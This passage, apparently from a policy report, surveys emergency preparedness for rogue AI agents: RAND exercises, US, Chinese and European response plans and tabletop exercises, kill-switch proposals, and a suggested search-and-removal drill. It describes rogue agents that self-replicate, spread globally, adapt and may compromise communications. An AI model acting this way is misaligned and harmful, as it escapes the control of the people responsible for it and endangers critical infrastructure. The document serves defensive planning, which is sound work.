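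Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, to find remaining copies, because these tools can't immediately cut off a system's power or connections. That order seems safer, since responders could try the tools while the rogue AI was already confined.

RAND concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably, even in combination. It recommends preventing such a crisis and coordinating with other countries beforehand, so that authorities can respond locally and quickly instead of taking drastic action alone. This conclusion is convincing for the extreme case Vermeer studied, an AI that had spread around the world and could survive without human maintainers. It is less relevant to a smaller population of agents that still depends on ordinary cloud companies.

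### Emergency plans in late 2026

Participants in RAND's 2025 exercises wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the ability to carry one out. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. In one exercise, players realised that they would be organising the response over telephone and internet systems that the agents might have compromised.

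The United States has a general plan for large cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. According to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, it dates from 2016, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update in December 2024. The plan's highest level, "black", covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. A large outbreak of rogue agents could reach that level. The plan would then help agencies coordinate, but it doesn't settle how to recognise and remove an agent that adapts.

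CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two exercises with companies and other governments. The second tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. This is the clearest example here of a government testing a written plan with the companies it would rely on. But the exercise covered cooperation and information sharing in AI security incidents generally, so it provides only limited evidence about an outbreak of self-replicating agents.

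US agencies issued more specific guidance after the incidents of 2026. In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting rogue-agent incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). In December, CISA issued further guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks and called for faster containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

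It is less clear who would lead a national response. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House left CISA out of the new task force. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators would have to carry out many of the emergency measures, so CISA's absence is a serious gap even if the task force has plenty of technical expertise.

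Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 set out how providers of generative AI should prepare for, monitor, respond to and recover from incidents, with four levels of severity. But the researchers consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped, and note that existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

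European governments have held exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis that involved AI. Such exercises help officials learn which decisions they would have to make, but they don't test whether technicians could carry those decisions out.

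Researchers have begun writing more detailed plans. Gruetzemacher singles out the playbook in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, as thorough and comparatively specific. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, workshop participant Peter Huang says there is "no plan, no manual" for AI-driven crises and doubts that anyone could write one covering every threat. A plan for this scenario could be much narrower, since responders already know which companies they would need to call.

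Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI company executives have been working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event, with much of their attention on the political reaction. OpenAI confirmed that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Some members of Congress want to require a kill switch on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A kill switch would be of little use against copies of an open-weight model.

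Governments may have secret plans that they have tested. A convincing test would measure how well responders can search real systems, rather than only having them discuss what they would do. For example, with cloud companies' agreement, organisers could place 200 harmless, non-replicating programs on servers in several countries. Responders would have a day to find and remove them, using the contacts and legal powers they would have in a real outbreak. The organisers would know where every program was, so they could count how many the responders missed.
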